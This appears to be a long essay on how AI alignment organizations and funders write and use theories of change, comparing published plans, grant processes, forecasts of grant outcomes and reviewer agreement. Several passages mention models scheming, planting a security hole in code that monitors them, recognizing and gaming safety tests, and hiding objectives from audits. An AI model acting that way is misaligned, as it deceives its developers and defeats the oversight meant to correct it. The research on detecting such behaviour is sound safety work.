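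The most serious weakness of these maps is that they are hard to refute. Suppose no developer adopts the audit. The nonprofit can still report that a developer hired one of its researchers, that a regulator cited its paper and that three testers have changed how they think about hidden objectives. These reports may be true and the changes valuable, but if any path counts as success, almost no result could show that the programme failed. Outcome mapping is especially vulnerable to this problem because its users assume that the programme contributed and don't try to establish how much. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group finds that ordinary programme theories often have untestable parts too. Adding routes and loops makes this worse unless the team also says which ones it expects to matter.

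Rogers cites two examples of this. Evaluators of England's Health Action Zones, partnerships that aimed to reduce health inequalities, found different theories of change across projects and even within them. They concluded that the evaluation had stretched the approach until it was "methodologically and theoretically fragile". In Finland, a reviewer found that evaluators of European Social Fund projects from 1995 to 1999 had concentrated on outputs such as innovation and new networks, and neglected whether these helped reduce unemployment.

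The evidence that the methods improve decisions comes mainly from people who use them. Wilson-Grau and Britt report that evaluators have applied outcome harvesting to hundreds of organizations, which shows that there is demand for the method but not that it leads to better choices. Staff from 44 projects had drawn their impact pathways by 2008, and ILAC's facilitators found that participants had far more energy for this than for filling in logframe boxes. The STEPS Centre, a British research centre that uses PIPA on its own projects, still finds the projects' eventual impact difficult and costly to assess, and has not worked out how to feed its monitoring results back into the analysis.

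The best example of a changed decision is the *Striga* project's revision of its package to include farmers' modifications. The evaluators also believed that their method had made the project concentrate more on impact, but they were judging their own method, and the monitoring might have worked just as well without a map.

The nonprofit can make its maps easier to refute by writing down in advance what would count against them, much as Weiss wanted people to state what they do *not* assume. For example, in January 2027 it could record that it will stop working with a testing team that hasn't run the audit on an unreleased model by March 2028, whatever else the team has done.

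## Reading the theories of change that alignment organizations publish

Outsiders can hold an organization to such a record only if the organization publishes it. Few research organizations used to publish any kind of theory-of-change diagram. In the early 2020s, a researcher asked about the practice on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want their work and donations to do as much good as possible. He had seen only two such diagrams from research organizations, and he had helped draw one of them.

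The diagram he had worked on belonged to Convergence Analysis, and the other to the Happier Lives Institute. Convergence had left out the arrows, partly because its activities and outcomes had so many connections that drawing them all would have cluttered the page. By Lemire and colleagues' definition, the diagram was therefore a logic model, not a theory of change. Without arrows, a reader can't tell which outcomes would suffer if Convergence dropped one of its activities.

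One person who replied had often argued with the leaders of such organizations about how much explicit planning to do, and had sometimes chosen between jobs on that basis. The leaders believed they had already thought about strategy while doing their work, and that a formal exercise wouldn't add enough to justify the time. The respondent had come to partly agree, because people with at least as much experience running organizations kept reaching the same view. This is one person's experience, and it explains why leaders skip the formal exercise better than why they don't publish, since leaders who have already worked out a strategy could write it down in an afternoon.

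More organizations have since published theories of change. In 2023, Apollo Research published an account of how auditing could lead to safety. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) runs a shared office for safety researchers, whose tenants have included Apollo Research and several training programmes. When LISA announced its research centre, it published a theory of change along with its track record, plans, and a discussion of the risks to the theory.

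Training programmes often publish criteria for success, but these cover only the early steps of a theory of change. ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp, teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to work on AI safety. According to Fox, ARENA judges itself by four criteria, which begin with attracting strong participants and teaching them the skills. Staff can check these within months. Meeting the criteria doesn't show that graduates go on to make any AI system safer.

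### The Shallow Review as a dataset

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is a much larger collection. The team gathered more than 3,000 links to papers and posts, mostly from the year ending in November 2025. They used a language model to filter and sort the links, then checked the results by hand and kept about 800. They spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects. Ten friends who work in AI safety reviewed the draft, and the team then asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check the parts closest to their own work.

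The review divides the field into 74 research agendas, not counting its entries on companies. Sixty-seven have their own theory of change. Another six, all kinds of iterative alignment, share one, the list of assumptions about language models examined in an earlier section. The entry on AI control, which tries to get useful work safely out of models that may be misaligned, has only a summary.

Only two of the 67 texts clearly identify who outside the research field would use the results. One covers measuring models' capabilities, which is meant to help frontier developers and regulators decide what security measures they need. The other covers AI tools that explain AI models. The tools' makers hope developers will invite them to improve internal processes. A few more texts mention researchers as the users. More than a third of the texts use "we", usually in phrases such as "we can detect"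 or "we can prevent". As with iterative alignment, this leaves unclear who would have to act.

None of the 67 theories of change includes a date. Seven are written as chains with arrows, some of them very short. The chain for sparse coding, a way of breaking a model's internal activity into simpler parts, has a single arrow from getting the parts to identifying deception, and no step for doing anything about the deception.

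Some entries do better on assumptions and tests. Researchers on "heuristic explanations" try to predict a model's behaviour, including rare extreme behaviour, by analysing how it works inside. They currently aim for predictions that are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from running the model on many samples, so others could tell if they missed this target. The entry on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides so that a human can judge, states that the aims of this work are probably not sufficient for safe AGI.

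Many entries also have a tag for how hard a version of the alignment problem the work is meant to solve. The tag can reveal an assumption that the text leaves out. For example, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety tags inoculation prompting as "average case", so it can't be counted on if models are skilled deceivers from the start.

These entries are poor evidence of what researchers believe, because the reviewers wrote or condensed many of them. The whole theory of change for the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, is "Fix formal epistemology to work out how to avoid deep training problems". The three or so people who work on it could presumably explain more. When an entry includes no adopter, the researchers may not have thought about adoption, or a reviewer with two hours may have left it out.

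The review also contained errors. A commenter from AE Studio found that the company's entry gave invented titles for the three papers listed as its outputs, although the links led to real work. The entry also listed a critique that didn't exist, with a URL that looked like a language model's placeholder. Arb Research has since corrected the titles. The review is a good index of what people are working on, but the researchers' own writing is a better basis for judging a particular agenda.

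### Five questions for a published statement

The earlier steps for building a map also work for reading one. They come down to five questions:

1. **What is the end result?** It should be a state of the world that somebody could recognize if it arrived.
2. **Who must act?** The answer should include people outside the organization, and a reason for them to act.
3. **Which assumptions does the organization name?** The useful ones could turn out to be false.
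4. **What would show that the plan had failed?** If every outcome counts as some kind of success, there is no answer.
5. **By when?** A date for hiring staff is not a date for a result.

Four organizations have described their plans in enough detail to try this. The oldest case is the 2021 plan of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. That plan is now mainly of historical interest. ARC's founder gave it in answer to a question, and METR's founder described METR's plan in a similarly informal way in 2026.

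The other two, Resolution and Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, published long essays. Resolution is a nonprofit that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders are researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies how models develop during training. The DeepMind team, which studies the internal workings of models, described its theories of change in December 2025, after a year of moving to a more pragmatic method.

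| | ARC, 2021 | METR, 2026 | Resolution, 2026 | Google DeepMind team, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End result | A training method that works now and leaves developers better placed for harder problems | An AI catastrophe does not take the world by surprise | Better grounds for confidence, before anyone trains a superintelligence, that it will be aligned | AGI goes well; more narrowly, people can tell whether a model that did harm was scheming or confused |
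| Who must act | Developers, and people who put pressure on them | Companies and political leaders, in general terms | Developers, in general terms | Other safety researchers, "stakeholders", and the people who train models |
| Assumptions named | If the method works, developers can probably be persuaded | Political will may be much greater later | Theory helps to filter automated research; AI becomes good enough at research in time | Partial understanding of a model is enough to be useful |
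| Sign of failure | None | None | The research finds only obstacles | Nobody outside interpretability uses the tools, or better training data works as well |
| By when | No date | No date | 40 to 80 staff in two years; no date for a result | Before AGI; no date |

### Comparing the four answers

Two of the end results are states of knowledge. METR wants to keep answering how dangerous current and near-future AI systems are, and to explain the answer without trying to persuade. But people can see a catastrophe coming and still fail to prevent it, so the plan also needs links from knowledge to action, and METR has several in mind. If political will increases, METR could help direct it into a better-informed response. It could also find faults that companies have missed in safety measures, and make companies more likely to share and analyse incidents in which a model misbehaves. A reader could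 check the link about company faults fairly soon by asking for an example, but the one about political will depends on events that METR doesn't control.

Google DeepMind's team has chosen a deliberately modest target, which is to gather evidence about whether a model was scheming or only confused in a particular incident. Suppose a model puts a security hole into the code that monitors it. Its developer should raise the alarm and look for a thorough fix if the model was scheming, but a much smaller response will do if it was confused. Investigating one incident is easier than proving that a model is aligned in general, but the team admits that this leaves a harder problem unsolved, which is what to do about a model that seems aligned but could be deceiving everyone. Somebody who reads only the broad goal of helping AGI to go well would not realize how much of the danger the plan leaves to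 others.

ARC is the most specific about adoption. It planned to describe its methods publicly, talk to people at the companies, help the companies implement the methods, and advise outside critics on what to demand. It thought companies that didn't care much about alignment might still follow its advice to look responsible to employees, funders, the public or competitors, if that advice became a recognized sign of good practice. This resembles Amodei's account of how job candidates spread good practices. ARC didn't identify which staff would make the decision, but a reader in 2021 could have asked people at a company whether these pressures existed.

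Resolution says much less about why a developer would use its work, although it recognizes the problem. It points out that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their largest models, and it calls doing so within two or three years an immense challenge. It mostly proposes to work at a larger scale, with more engineers, more automated research, and several lines of theory in one organization. It also believes that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them empirical. If that is true, the companies may have little interest in methods that come from theory, however well engineered they are.

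Resolution's main protection against failure is its plan to pursue many approaches at once, since it doesn't know of any that is highly likely to work. It hopes that partial successes in one area will fill gaps in another. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, has defended its own mixture of agendas on similar grounds, arguing that different ones might prove useful in different scenarios.

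A portfolio helps only with links that the bets don't share. Suppose an organization makes five independent bets, each with a 10 per cent chance of producing a method that works. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If there is also a 30 per cent chance, shared by every bet, that developers are willing to adopt outside methods, the chance that a working method gets used is only about 12 per cent. Ten bets would raise it to about 20 per cent, but no number of bets could raise it above 30. Automation is another shared link in Resolution's plan, because if AI systems turn out to be poor at this research, every bet slows down.

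Resolution is unusually open about its assumptions, though. It says that all its bets could fail and that it isn't confident automation will work in time, even if the AI systems involved are not scheming. It expects developers to keep some frontier models from outsiders who lack strong security, and notes that developers may not be alone in deciding who gets access. The nonprofit with the audit assumed it could get access with a signed agreement, so it should probably ask what security a developer would require and whether six people could afford it.

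Google DeepMind's essay is also useful to the nonprofit, which planned to write its audit questions from real conversations so that models wouldn't recognize the audit. The DeepMind team thinks that making tests more realistic helps for a while but will probably fail in the long run, as models learn to recognize even realistic tests. It suggests altering a model's internal activity during the test to suppress its awareness of being tested. This can fail too, but for different reasons, so it would be a better hedge than another batch of realistic questions. Other organizations' assumptions are often the most useful part of what they publish, since those organizations may have tested something that a small team has only guessed at.

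The DeepMind team also gives the best sign of failure. For some of its applied work, it wants to see whether people outside interpretability research use the tools on real problems. It sensibly adds that use by fans of interpretability is little evidence. The team compares its methods for improving training with the simpler option of getting better data, and expects that a method would have to be very successful before a company changed its standard training software to use it. A reader could check in a year whether any of this had happened.

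By contrast, ARC's fallback makes it harder for its plan to fail. ARC thought that even if no company adopted its method, alignment researchers would be much better off with a proposal they could all support and argue for. That may well be true, but it means a failure at the adoption link would count as a partial success. Similarly, if Resolution's researchers find only obstacles, it intends to say so loudly, which it thinks is easier from outside a company. Such a warning could be very valuable, but Resolution doesn't say how long it would pursue an approach before treating the difficulties as evidence that alignment is hard rather than as a reason to keep trying.

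The most obvious gap is the lack of dates. Resolution's figures for staff and money are inputs, and it could find the method it is looking for with 20 employees or still be no closer to a safe superintelligence with 80 in 2028. It says superintelligence may arrive in the next few years, so readers can work out when its results would come too late. ARC's 2021 plan doesn't give readers enough information to do that, and five years later nobody can use it to judge whether the work is behind schedule.

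METR's case gives another reason to date a statement. Its founder believes its theory of change has been fairly constant throughout its existence, but admits to an unreliable memory and thinks earlier versions may have put more emphasis on conditional commitments, the now-disputed promises by companies to take certain measures if their models reach certain capabilities. A dated paragraph from each year would have shown whether the theory changed. It would also have protected METR from the suspicion that it had adjusted its story afterwards, which even an honest organization can't easily disprove without such a record.

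An adequate statement can be short. The nonprofit could publish this one:

> By December 2028, we want a frontier developer to have held back and retrained a model because our audit found a hidden objective. The developer's testing team must run the audit, and the people who approve releases must believe the result. We assume that objectives that arise on their own leave the same traces as the ones we plant, and that models don't recognize the audit. If we have no access to a large model by June 2027, we will switch to open models. If a testing team we work with has not run the audit on an unreleased model by March 2028, we will stop working with that team.

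This is about 110 words and answers all five questions. It leaves out the 1.5 per cent estimate, which the nonprofit might add if it thought the figure wouldn't put readers off.

### Objections to LISA's plan

Few published plans seem to attract detailed criticism, but one reader raised several objections to LISA's plan on the Effective Altruism Forum. The plan showed a possible route to impact but did not specify who would do what by when, and the reader thought that organizations tend to neglect such plans once they have written them. The reader also objected that the plan had many stages and would take a long time while AI was developing fast, and that its last stages depended on a single channel, with no alternative if it failed.

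The number of stages is the weakest of these objections, because drawing a plan in more detail doesn't make it less likely to succeed. The time a plan takes is a better reason to worry. If a plan has eight stages that must happen in order and each takes four months, it takes 32 months even if nothing goes wrong. By then, the models it was meant to make safer will probably have successors.

An office also affects the end result only indirectly. LISA describes its mission as supporting education and research, which it does by giving safety projects in London resources and a community. Its tenants then have to do good research, and somebody else has to use it. LISA can't set dates for its tenants' discoveries, but it could set them for the parts it controls, such as housing a certain number of groups and checking whether they work better there than elsewhere.

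The objection to a single final channel is the strongest. It is the same problem as the shared link in a portfolio of bets. LISA can host dozens of very different projects, but if all their results have to reach the world through one channel, the variety won't protect the plan when that channel fails. The nonprofit's own map had this weakness until it added a regulator as a second route to adoption.

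The reader proposed a critical path plan, like those NASA used for the Apollo programme. To make one, planners list the tasks, estimate how long each takes, and note which tasks must wait for others. The longest chain of dependent tasks is the critical path, and a delay to any task on it delays the whole project. Such a plan would supply the missing dates but not a second channel, because the method only schedules tasks the planners have already listed. It also requires reasonable time estimates, which engineers can often give for building a rocket but nobody can give for a research discovery.

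The reader's other suggestion, that LISA run joint workshops and training with government and academic bodies that prepare for threats and disasters, would do more to address the channel. This might bring some benefit sooner, because it doesn't have to wait for a tenant's research to succeed and for a developer to adopt it. It assumes that those bodies would have wanted to take part, which LISA would have had to check.

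Programmes that train researchers also assume that people will still be doing the research. A critic of MATS argued that if AI companies rely on AI systems for alignment research, most of what today's trainees produce will soon be overtaken. The critic wanted programmes to train people to find weaknesses in research rather than produce more of it, because humans will still need to understand and check what AI systems propose. MATS replied that the distinction between producing and criticising research is less clear than it sounds, since two systems that generate ideas can also criticise each other's. But this does little to show that human trainees will be needed for either job. ARENA or MATS could answer the critic more directly by publishing what they expect graduates to do in two years that AI systems won't do better.

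### What donors and recruits are not told

A theory of change on a website usually has a practical purpose, such as attracting money or staff. LISA's announcement invites organizations to apply for desks, most of which they have to pay for, and supporters to donate through Manifund. When LISA later advertised for a chief executive, it referred candidates to its theory of change. Resolution wants to raise $100–150 million initially and prepare to raise at least ten times as much. Its essay also gives reasons why leading theorists would want to join, including the reputations of the people already there.

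This affects what the organizations have reason to write. Donors and recruits both want to know why the work matters and why this team should do it, and the published statements cover both points well. The organizations have less reason to include a discouraging probability of success, and little reason to say when they would give up, because a recruit about to move to another country may not want to hear it. None of the four gives a probability that its whole plan will succeed or a date on which it would stop.

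Organizations may leave adoption out of their published theories for a different reason. An organization that hopes to work with a developer can't easily write that the developer's testing team ignored its last three reports, and it may have signed an agreement not to. METR wants to be neutral and to explain rather than persuade, which would be difficult if it published a list of the executives it needed to influence. So an organization may have thought about who needs to act on its work even if its published theory doesn't mention them. Some may well keep a franker internal version, just as the nonprofit holds its pre-mortem in private.

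Organizations sometimes volunteer awkward facts, so the commercial motive doesn't explain everything. Resolution says it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as other groups. It doesn't plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, and admits that this could reduce opportunities for researchers early in their careers. It calls this effect unwelcome, asks for ideas on how to prevent it, and says it will argue for smaller organizations when it talks to funders. The plan could cause these harms if it succeeded, and neither of the applicants to Manifund described harms of that kind.

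They are also harms that a large donor might overlook fairly easily. Resolution says less about a more serious harm, which is that a better theory of how models learn might help companies build more capable models as well as safer ones. Resolution intends to publish openly and quickly by default, subject to a review for possible misuse, but it doesn't explain what would lead it to withhold something. A funder deciding whether to give $100 million could reasonably ask for an example.

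Google DeepMind's team wrote mainly for other researchers it hoped to interest in similar work, and it lists more technical drawbacks than the other three statements do. The team says, for instance, that interpretability has only a limited advantage in AI control, partly because nobody can reliably measure how much it adds to a complicated set of safeguards. Four statements are too few to show that the audience made the difference, and the DeepMind team also had more technical results to discuss. Still, people who plan to spend a year on a method have good reason to want to know where it fails, and they can usually tell when an author is hiding something.

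Job candidates are better placed than most readers to learn what a published theory of change leaves out. In an interview, they can ask who last used the organization's results, what that person did differently, and which project the organization most recently stopped because it wasn't working. A leader should be able to answer these questions even if they have thought about strategy only in the course of other work.

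## How alignment funders use theories of change

A funder can ask an applicant the same questions, and also ask for a better plan before paying for it. The Alignment Project, a grant programme for alignment research, works roughly this way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, leads it for a coalition of governments, companies and charities.

### A proposal's route through the Alignment Project

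Suppose the nonprofit with the audit applied under the rules of the first round, which opened in July 2025. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, it would first submit an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem and proposed solution, 500 on deliverables and dates, and 200 on the budget. The form has no separate space for a theory of change, so the nonprofit would have to include one in these answers. Its 110-word public statement would take up about a fifth of the first answer's word limit.

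Reviewers judge each entry on five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionable results and the team's ability to deliver them. Applicants address the theory of change mainly under "actionable", where they should describe tangible outputs and pathways for impact. These can include plans to disseminate the findings, share them with key stakeholders "and/or" apply them in practice. Because of the "and/or", an applicant could perhaps pass with a conference talk and a mailing list, without explaining why anybody would adopt the result. Under the guidance, applicants should also consider what industry or regulators need. The nonprofit would do better to name a developer's testing team and describe what that team would do with the audit.

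The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds that a successful application must pass all five criteria, so a convincing route to impact can't make up for a method that won't work. It also says that relevance, feasibility and practical impact do the most to get an application shortlisted, provided the work is also sound and novel.

A shortlisted applicant gets a research sponsor, a member of the institute's staff who spends three or four weeks helping improve the proposal. The sponsor comments on the scope, method, risks and budget, and checks the final version before the applicant submits it. The institute keeps sponsors off the panel that judges the proposals to avoid "advocacy bias", since people who have spent weeks improving a proposal will probably want it to win.

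An applicant who admits a weakness may lose the money. Aid agencies never really solved this problem, but this arrangement eases it. The nonprofit could tell its sponsor that no developer has agreed to give it access, and get help with a fallback, without telling somebody who is about to vote on the grant. But the sponsor still works for the funder and may monitor the project afterwards, so the nonprofit might not be completely frank.

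Each funder in the coalition may also score proposals by its own criteria, and the funders have different priorities. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a set of short profiles, describes Schmidt Sciences as focused on academic research, with a wider AI portfolio that includes work to speed up AI capabilities. Another backer, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, tries to fill urgent gaps quickly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are also in the coalition. That might help the nonprofit reach a possible adopter, although the people who score grants at a company may not be the ones who test its models.

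The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applications, about one in eight, and funded 60 of those.

More than nine in ten of the rejections therefore happened before any sponsor had worked on the applicant's theory of change. Those applicants got no individual feedback, so they couldn't tell whether they had been rejected because of their pathway to impact. The applicants who got help had already written the most convincing entries. A small staff probably couldn't have helped all 800, but it might have been able to send a sentence of explanation to the applicants who failed only on "actionable".

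The programme began with about £15 million. New partners brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. This total is for the whole programme, and the 60 projects may not have received all of it. The institute planned to open a second round in summer 2026, and its rules allow rejected applicants to revise and resubmit their proposals.

The institute has published summaries of three winning projects. One, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, is about optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but researchers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions training will settle on. The team's optimiser should follow a known probability distribution. The team will test whether it works at a meaningful scale, and then whether this predictability lets people steer training toward aligned models.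 These are two clear links in a theory of change, and they could fail separately. The summary doesn't explain why a developer would replace an optimiser that already works, though the full application may.

The institute normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on milestones, and checks a final report against the agreed outcomes. It recommends that projects last six to 24 months. Within that time it can easily check whether the nonprofit has produced an audit, but a developer might not adopt the audit until after the final report.

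### When the funder supplies the theory

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, has asked applicants for much less. Applicants to its *Request for Proposals* (2025), issued under its former name, Open Philanthropy, began with a 300-word expression of interest. The funder expected to spend about $40 million on the call over five months. Most of the theory of change was in the call itself, which listed 21 research areas and described two scenarios that worried the funder. In the first, AI systems about as capable as people do much of the world's office work and develop goals that conflict with those of their users. In the second, AI becomes far more capable than people, and methods that rely on AI being unable to outsmart people stop working. Staff might ask applicants to connect a proposal to one of these scenarios.

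This suits researchers new to the field, whom the funder wanted to attract. A statistician can propose a better way to estimate how often a model does something rare and dangerous. They don't first have to work out how AI might cause a catastrophe, because the funder has already thought about that, probably for longer than they have.

The disadvantage is that the funder's mistakes carry over to every grant. If 50 applicants build on the same two scenarios, one false assumption affects all their projects. If they wrote their own theories, many would also be poor, but in different ways. Coefficient Giving acknowledged part of this risk, writing that its list favoured areas its evaluators already knew and wasn't meant to be an objective ranking. It would consider proposals for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, but set a high bar for them. The two scenarios also focus on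 what AI systems might do, with little about who would adopt the research.

*Our grantmaking process*, from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), puts a clear theory of change first among the things the fund's managers look for. They want a concrete idea of how the work could reduce the risk from AI, but they will still fund a project with a vaguer case if they think it is good enough. The list also includes track record, what extra money would achieve, effects on the field, and how much the fund would learn from the grant.

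A grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, shows how that last consideration can work. ARM Fund's managers made the grant while working through the older Long-Term Future Fund, when other funders doubted the value of technical communication outside papers and long blog posts. They made it partly to find out whether such videos could have an effect. For a grant like this, a theory of change is useful if it identifies the uncertain link that the funded work will test, even if nobody can yet argue that the link will hold.

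One manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. The others can read that assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Negative scores matter because the managers think some grants do harm, for example by speeding up AI progress or making a dangerous company look responsible. An average can hide such a concern, though. If two managers give a proposal +5 and a third gives it −2 because a developer might use the results to excuse weaker monitoring, the average is about 2.7, which passes at a threshold of 2.5 but not at 3. The Alignment Project's rule that a proposal must pass every criterion would prevent this only if harm were a criterion, and it isn't listed separately.

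### Grantmakers' judgment and time

In March 2026, a grantmaker who had just spent two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team said that grantmakers can comment on an applicant's theory of change, ask for a budget that expands one part of the project and shrinks another, or make the second half of the grant depend on milestones. They also have to judge whether a particular team can carry out a plan that looks sound on paper. In the nonprofit's case, a grantmaker would have to judge whether six researchers who have never sat in on a release decision can persuade the people who make those decisions.

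The grantmaker who investigates a proposal often isn't the person who approves it. According to the same account, much of the grantmaker's work is explaining a good proposal to a senior colleague who has little time and doesn't know the area. A short theory of change helps because the grantmaker can repeat it accurately in a meeting.

Some grants start with the funder, whose staff identify a gap, outline an organization that could fill it, and look for a founder. Coefficient Giving closed a call for proposals on AI governance partly to free up staff for this work. In these cases, the funder writes the theory of change and the founder has to decide whether to believe it.

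The former grantmaker estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. Together they directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and the total for 2026 seemed likely to exceed a billion. The estimate was rough and took about 20 minutes. If 60 people directed $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for nearly $17 million. The grantmaker also wrote that plausibly good proposals at Coefficient Giving regularly waited too long or were rejected because nobody had time to assess them properly. The grantmaker was about to join another funder and wanted to persuade more people to enter the field, so had some reason to stress the shortage.

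The Survival and Flourishing Fund spends less time on each decision than Coefficient Giving does. One person who has occasionally worked for it as a temporary grantmaker says that these grantmakers investigate for a month or two, then give millions of dollars to organizations that seem good and short of money. This person found the practice hard to reconcile with Coefficient Giving's appeals for more staff, because Coefficient Giving could use the quick method too if it works, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund may be doing harm if it doesn't.

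A manager at Coefficient Giving replied that a good organization can be short of money because, for example, it wants a wider range of funders or nobody has read its latest request yet. The manager also knew of unfavourable information about some of the other fund's grantees, and wondered whether people with more time would have chosen them. The disagreement is partly about how much investigation a theory of change needs. Nobody seems to have checked whether grants made after a long investigation turn out better.

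### Forecasting what a grant would change

AI forecasters can produce a first assessment far more cheaply than any grantmaker. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* used the company's AI system to estimate the prospects of 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking funding in July 2026. It estimated how each would do with no donation, with part of the remaining request, and with all of it. The 54 estimates cost $57 in total.

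FutureSearch wanted to compare what would happen with and without a particular donation. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a post by one of its employees, explains why this differs from asking how often funded projects succeed. Donors choose projects they expect to succeed, so a donation is evidence that a project is promising. Suppose a donor funds the best ten of 50 projects, and five of the ten succeed, compared with eight of the other 40. The success rates are 50 and 20 per cent, but if the ten would have succeeded 45 per cent of the time anyway, the money raised their success rate by only five percentage points. The estimate of what would happen without the donation also has to account for other donors, who might fund the project instead.

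FutureSearch then needed an outcome that it could apply to very different projects. It asked whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a costly and publicly documented action that relied on work the project produced after 1 August 2026. It made this specific for each proposal, as in these seven cases:

| Proposal | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Amount requested | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation |
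|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (campaigning) | 250 lawmakers from G7 countries other than the US on its public statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% |
| GPAI Policy Lab (ways to verify how a model was trained) | An outside body uses, pilots or cites its results | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% |
| Transluce (tools for examining AI systems) | Two developers or government institutes document using its tools in official evaluations | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% |
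| AI Safety Camp (research by newcomers) | Recognized safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |
| Forethought (research and policy) | Two official policy documents cite its research as a basis for action | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% |
| Timaeus (how models develop) | Two unaffiliated groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |
| Tarbell Center (journalism) | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% |

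A donor who looked only at the chance of success would choose the Tarbell Center, where the money would make almost no difference. It would make just as little difference to Timaeus, which has merged into Resolution, an organization with large funders of its own. For ControlAI, $250,000 would raise the chance of success to 54 per cent, so the first quarter of the money buys about half of the gain. Comparisons between projects are much less useful. Raising the chance of success by ten percentage points costs far less for AI Safety Camp than for Transluce, but two adopted outputs from newcomers may matter much less than two developers changing how they evaluate models.

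Many of the estimates depended heavily on how strict these definitions were. FutureSearch says Transluce's main obstacle is documentation, because many developers already use its tools privately but rarely name such tools in official reports. Anthropic did name one in its report on Claude 4. Forethought's staff advise people at AI companies, but governments and companies seldom cite an outside group as the basis for a policy. The AI Futures Project's best-known reports don't count because they came out before August 2026. Transluce's 21 per cent is therefore the estimated chance that it will meet the strict definition, not the chance that somebody will use its tools.

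The nonprofit's figures show that a forecast of documented adoption is very different from a forecast of safety. The first three links give a 6 per cent chance that a developer adopts the audit (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3). If half of adopters mention it in public, the chance of documented adoption is 3 per cent. This leaves out adopters who don't mention the audit, as well as the last two links, where the developer acts on a finding and the action protects users. A developer could document the audit in every safety report for two years without ever delaying a release.

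Such a measure would also record a success if a government cited research that was wrong. It mostly misses researcher training and private advice, which by Dafoe's account could be most of the value. FutureSearch had to leave out some projects, including a community workspace and a public awareness project, because the outcome didn't suit them. It also cautions that its system looks less closely at warning signs that barely affect the forecast, so donors should investigate further before giving. If funders based grants on this measure, grantees would have good reason to seek citations when they should be finding out what developers need.

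Nobody will know how accurate the forecasts are until the end of 2028. FutureSearch, which sells the forecaster, reports that it has beaten leading general-purpose AI agents on thousands of other questions. The company also gave the same task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for three of the proposals. The two estimates were nearly the same for Transluce. Claude Code estimated a 55 per cent chance for ControlAI with no donation, compared with FutureSearch's 39, because it accepted the group's own count of its supporters. It estimated 28 per cent for the GPAI Policy Lab, compared with FutureSearch's 11, because it found favourable evidence that FutureSearch had missed, namely that the lab's chief executive sits on an expert panel that advises on the EU's AI law and that enforcement of the relevant rules had just begun.

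Those gaps of 16 and 17 points are larger than the effect of a full donation on most of the 18 projects, where the median effect was 13 points. The estimated effects may be more reliable than the forecast levels, because a mistake about how many supporters ControlAI has would shift all three of its forecasts in the same direction. But a donor shouldn't choose between two projects because one gains 11 points and the other 13.

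### Whether reviewers agree about proposals

Human reviewers may not do much better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge safety research proposals, and it also measures how often experienced researchers agree with one another. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers read each proposal and scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

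Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences between proposals with those of the two people in the other pair, who had taken no part in the discussion. Random choices would agree 50 per cent of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

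Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Agreement rose only for judgments in which the researcher was strongly confident, which were fewer than one in five after discussion. It rose further when the researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The final test contains 92 pairs that meet both conditions, with an estimated agreement of 77 per cent. A more direct comparison, on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83 per cent.

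These figures probably make funders look worse than they are. The model's proposals had already gone through several rounds of selection, so they may have been closer in quality than a typical pile of applications. The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or about six minutes each. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. The researchers also knew nothing about who would do the work, which grantmakers consider important. But a funder with 800 applications may not have much longer for each one at the first stage.

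In 23 per cent of cases, the researchers disagreed because they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to other models or how future AI systems would behave. Assumptions like these should be written into a theory of change. That would let two reviewers quickly find out what they disagreed about, though it wouldn't make them agree. In another 21 per cent, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of progress. In 17 per cent, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 6 per cent both found the text confusing, problems that clearer writing could largely fix.

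The test also measures only whether researchers share a preference. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research, so researchers who all expected the same technique to work could agree and still be wrong.

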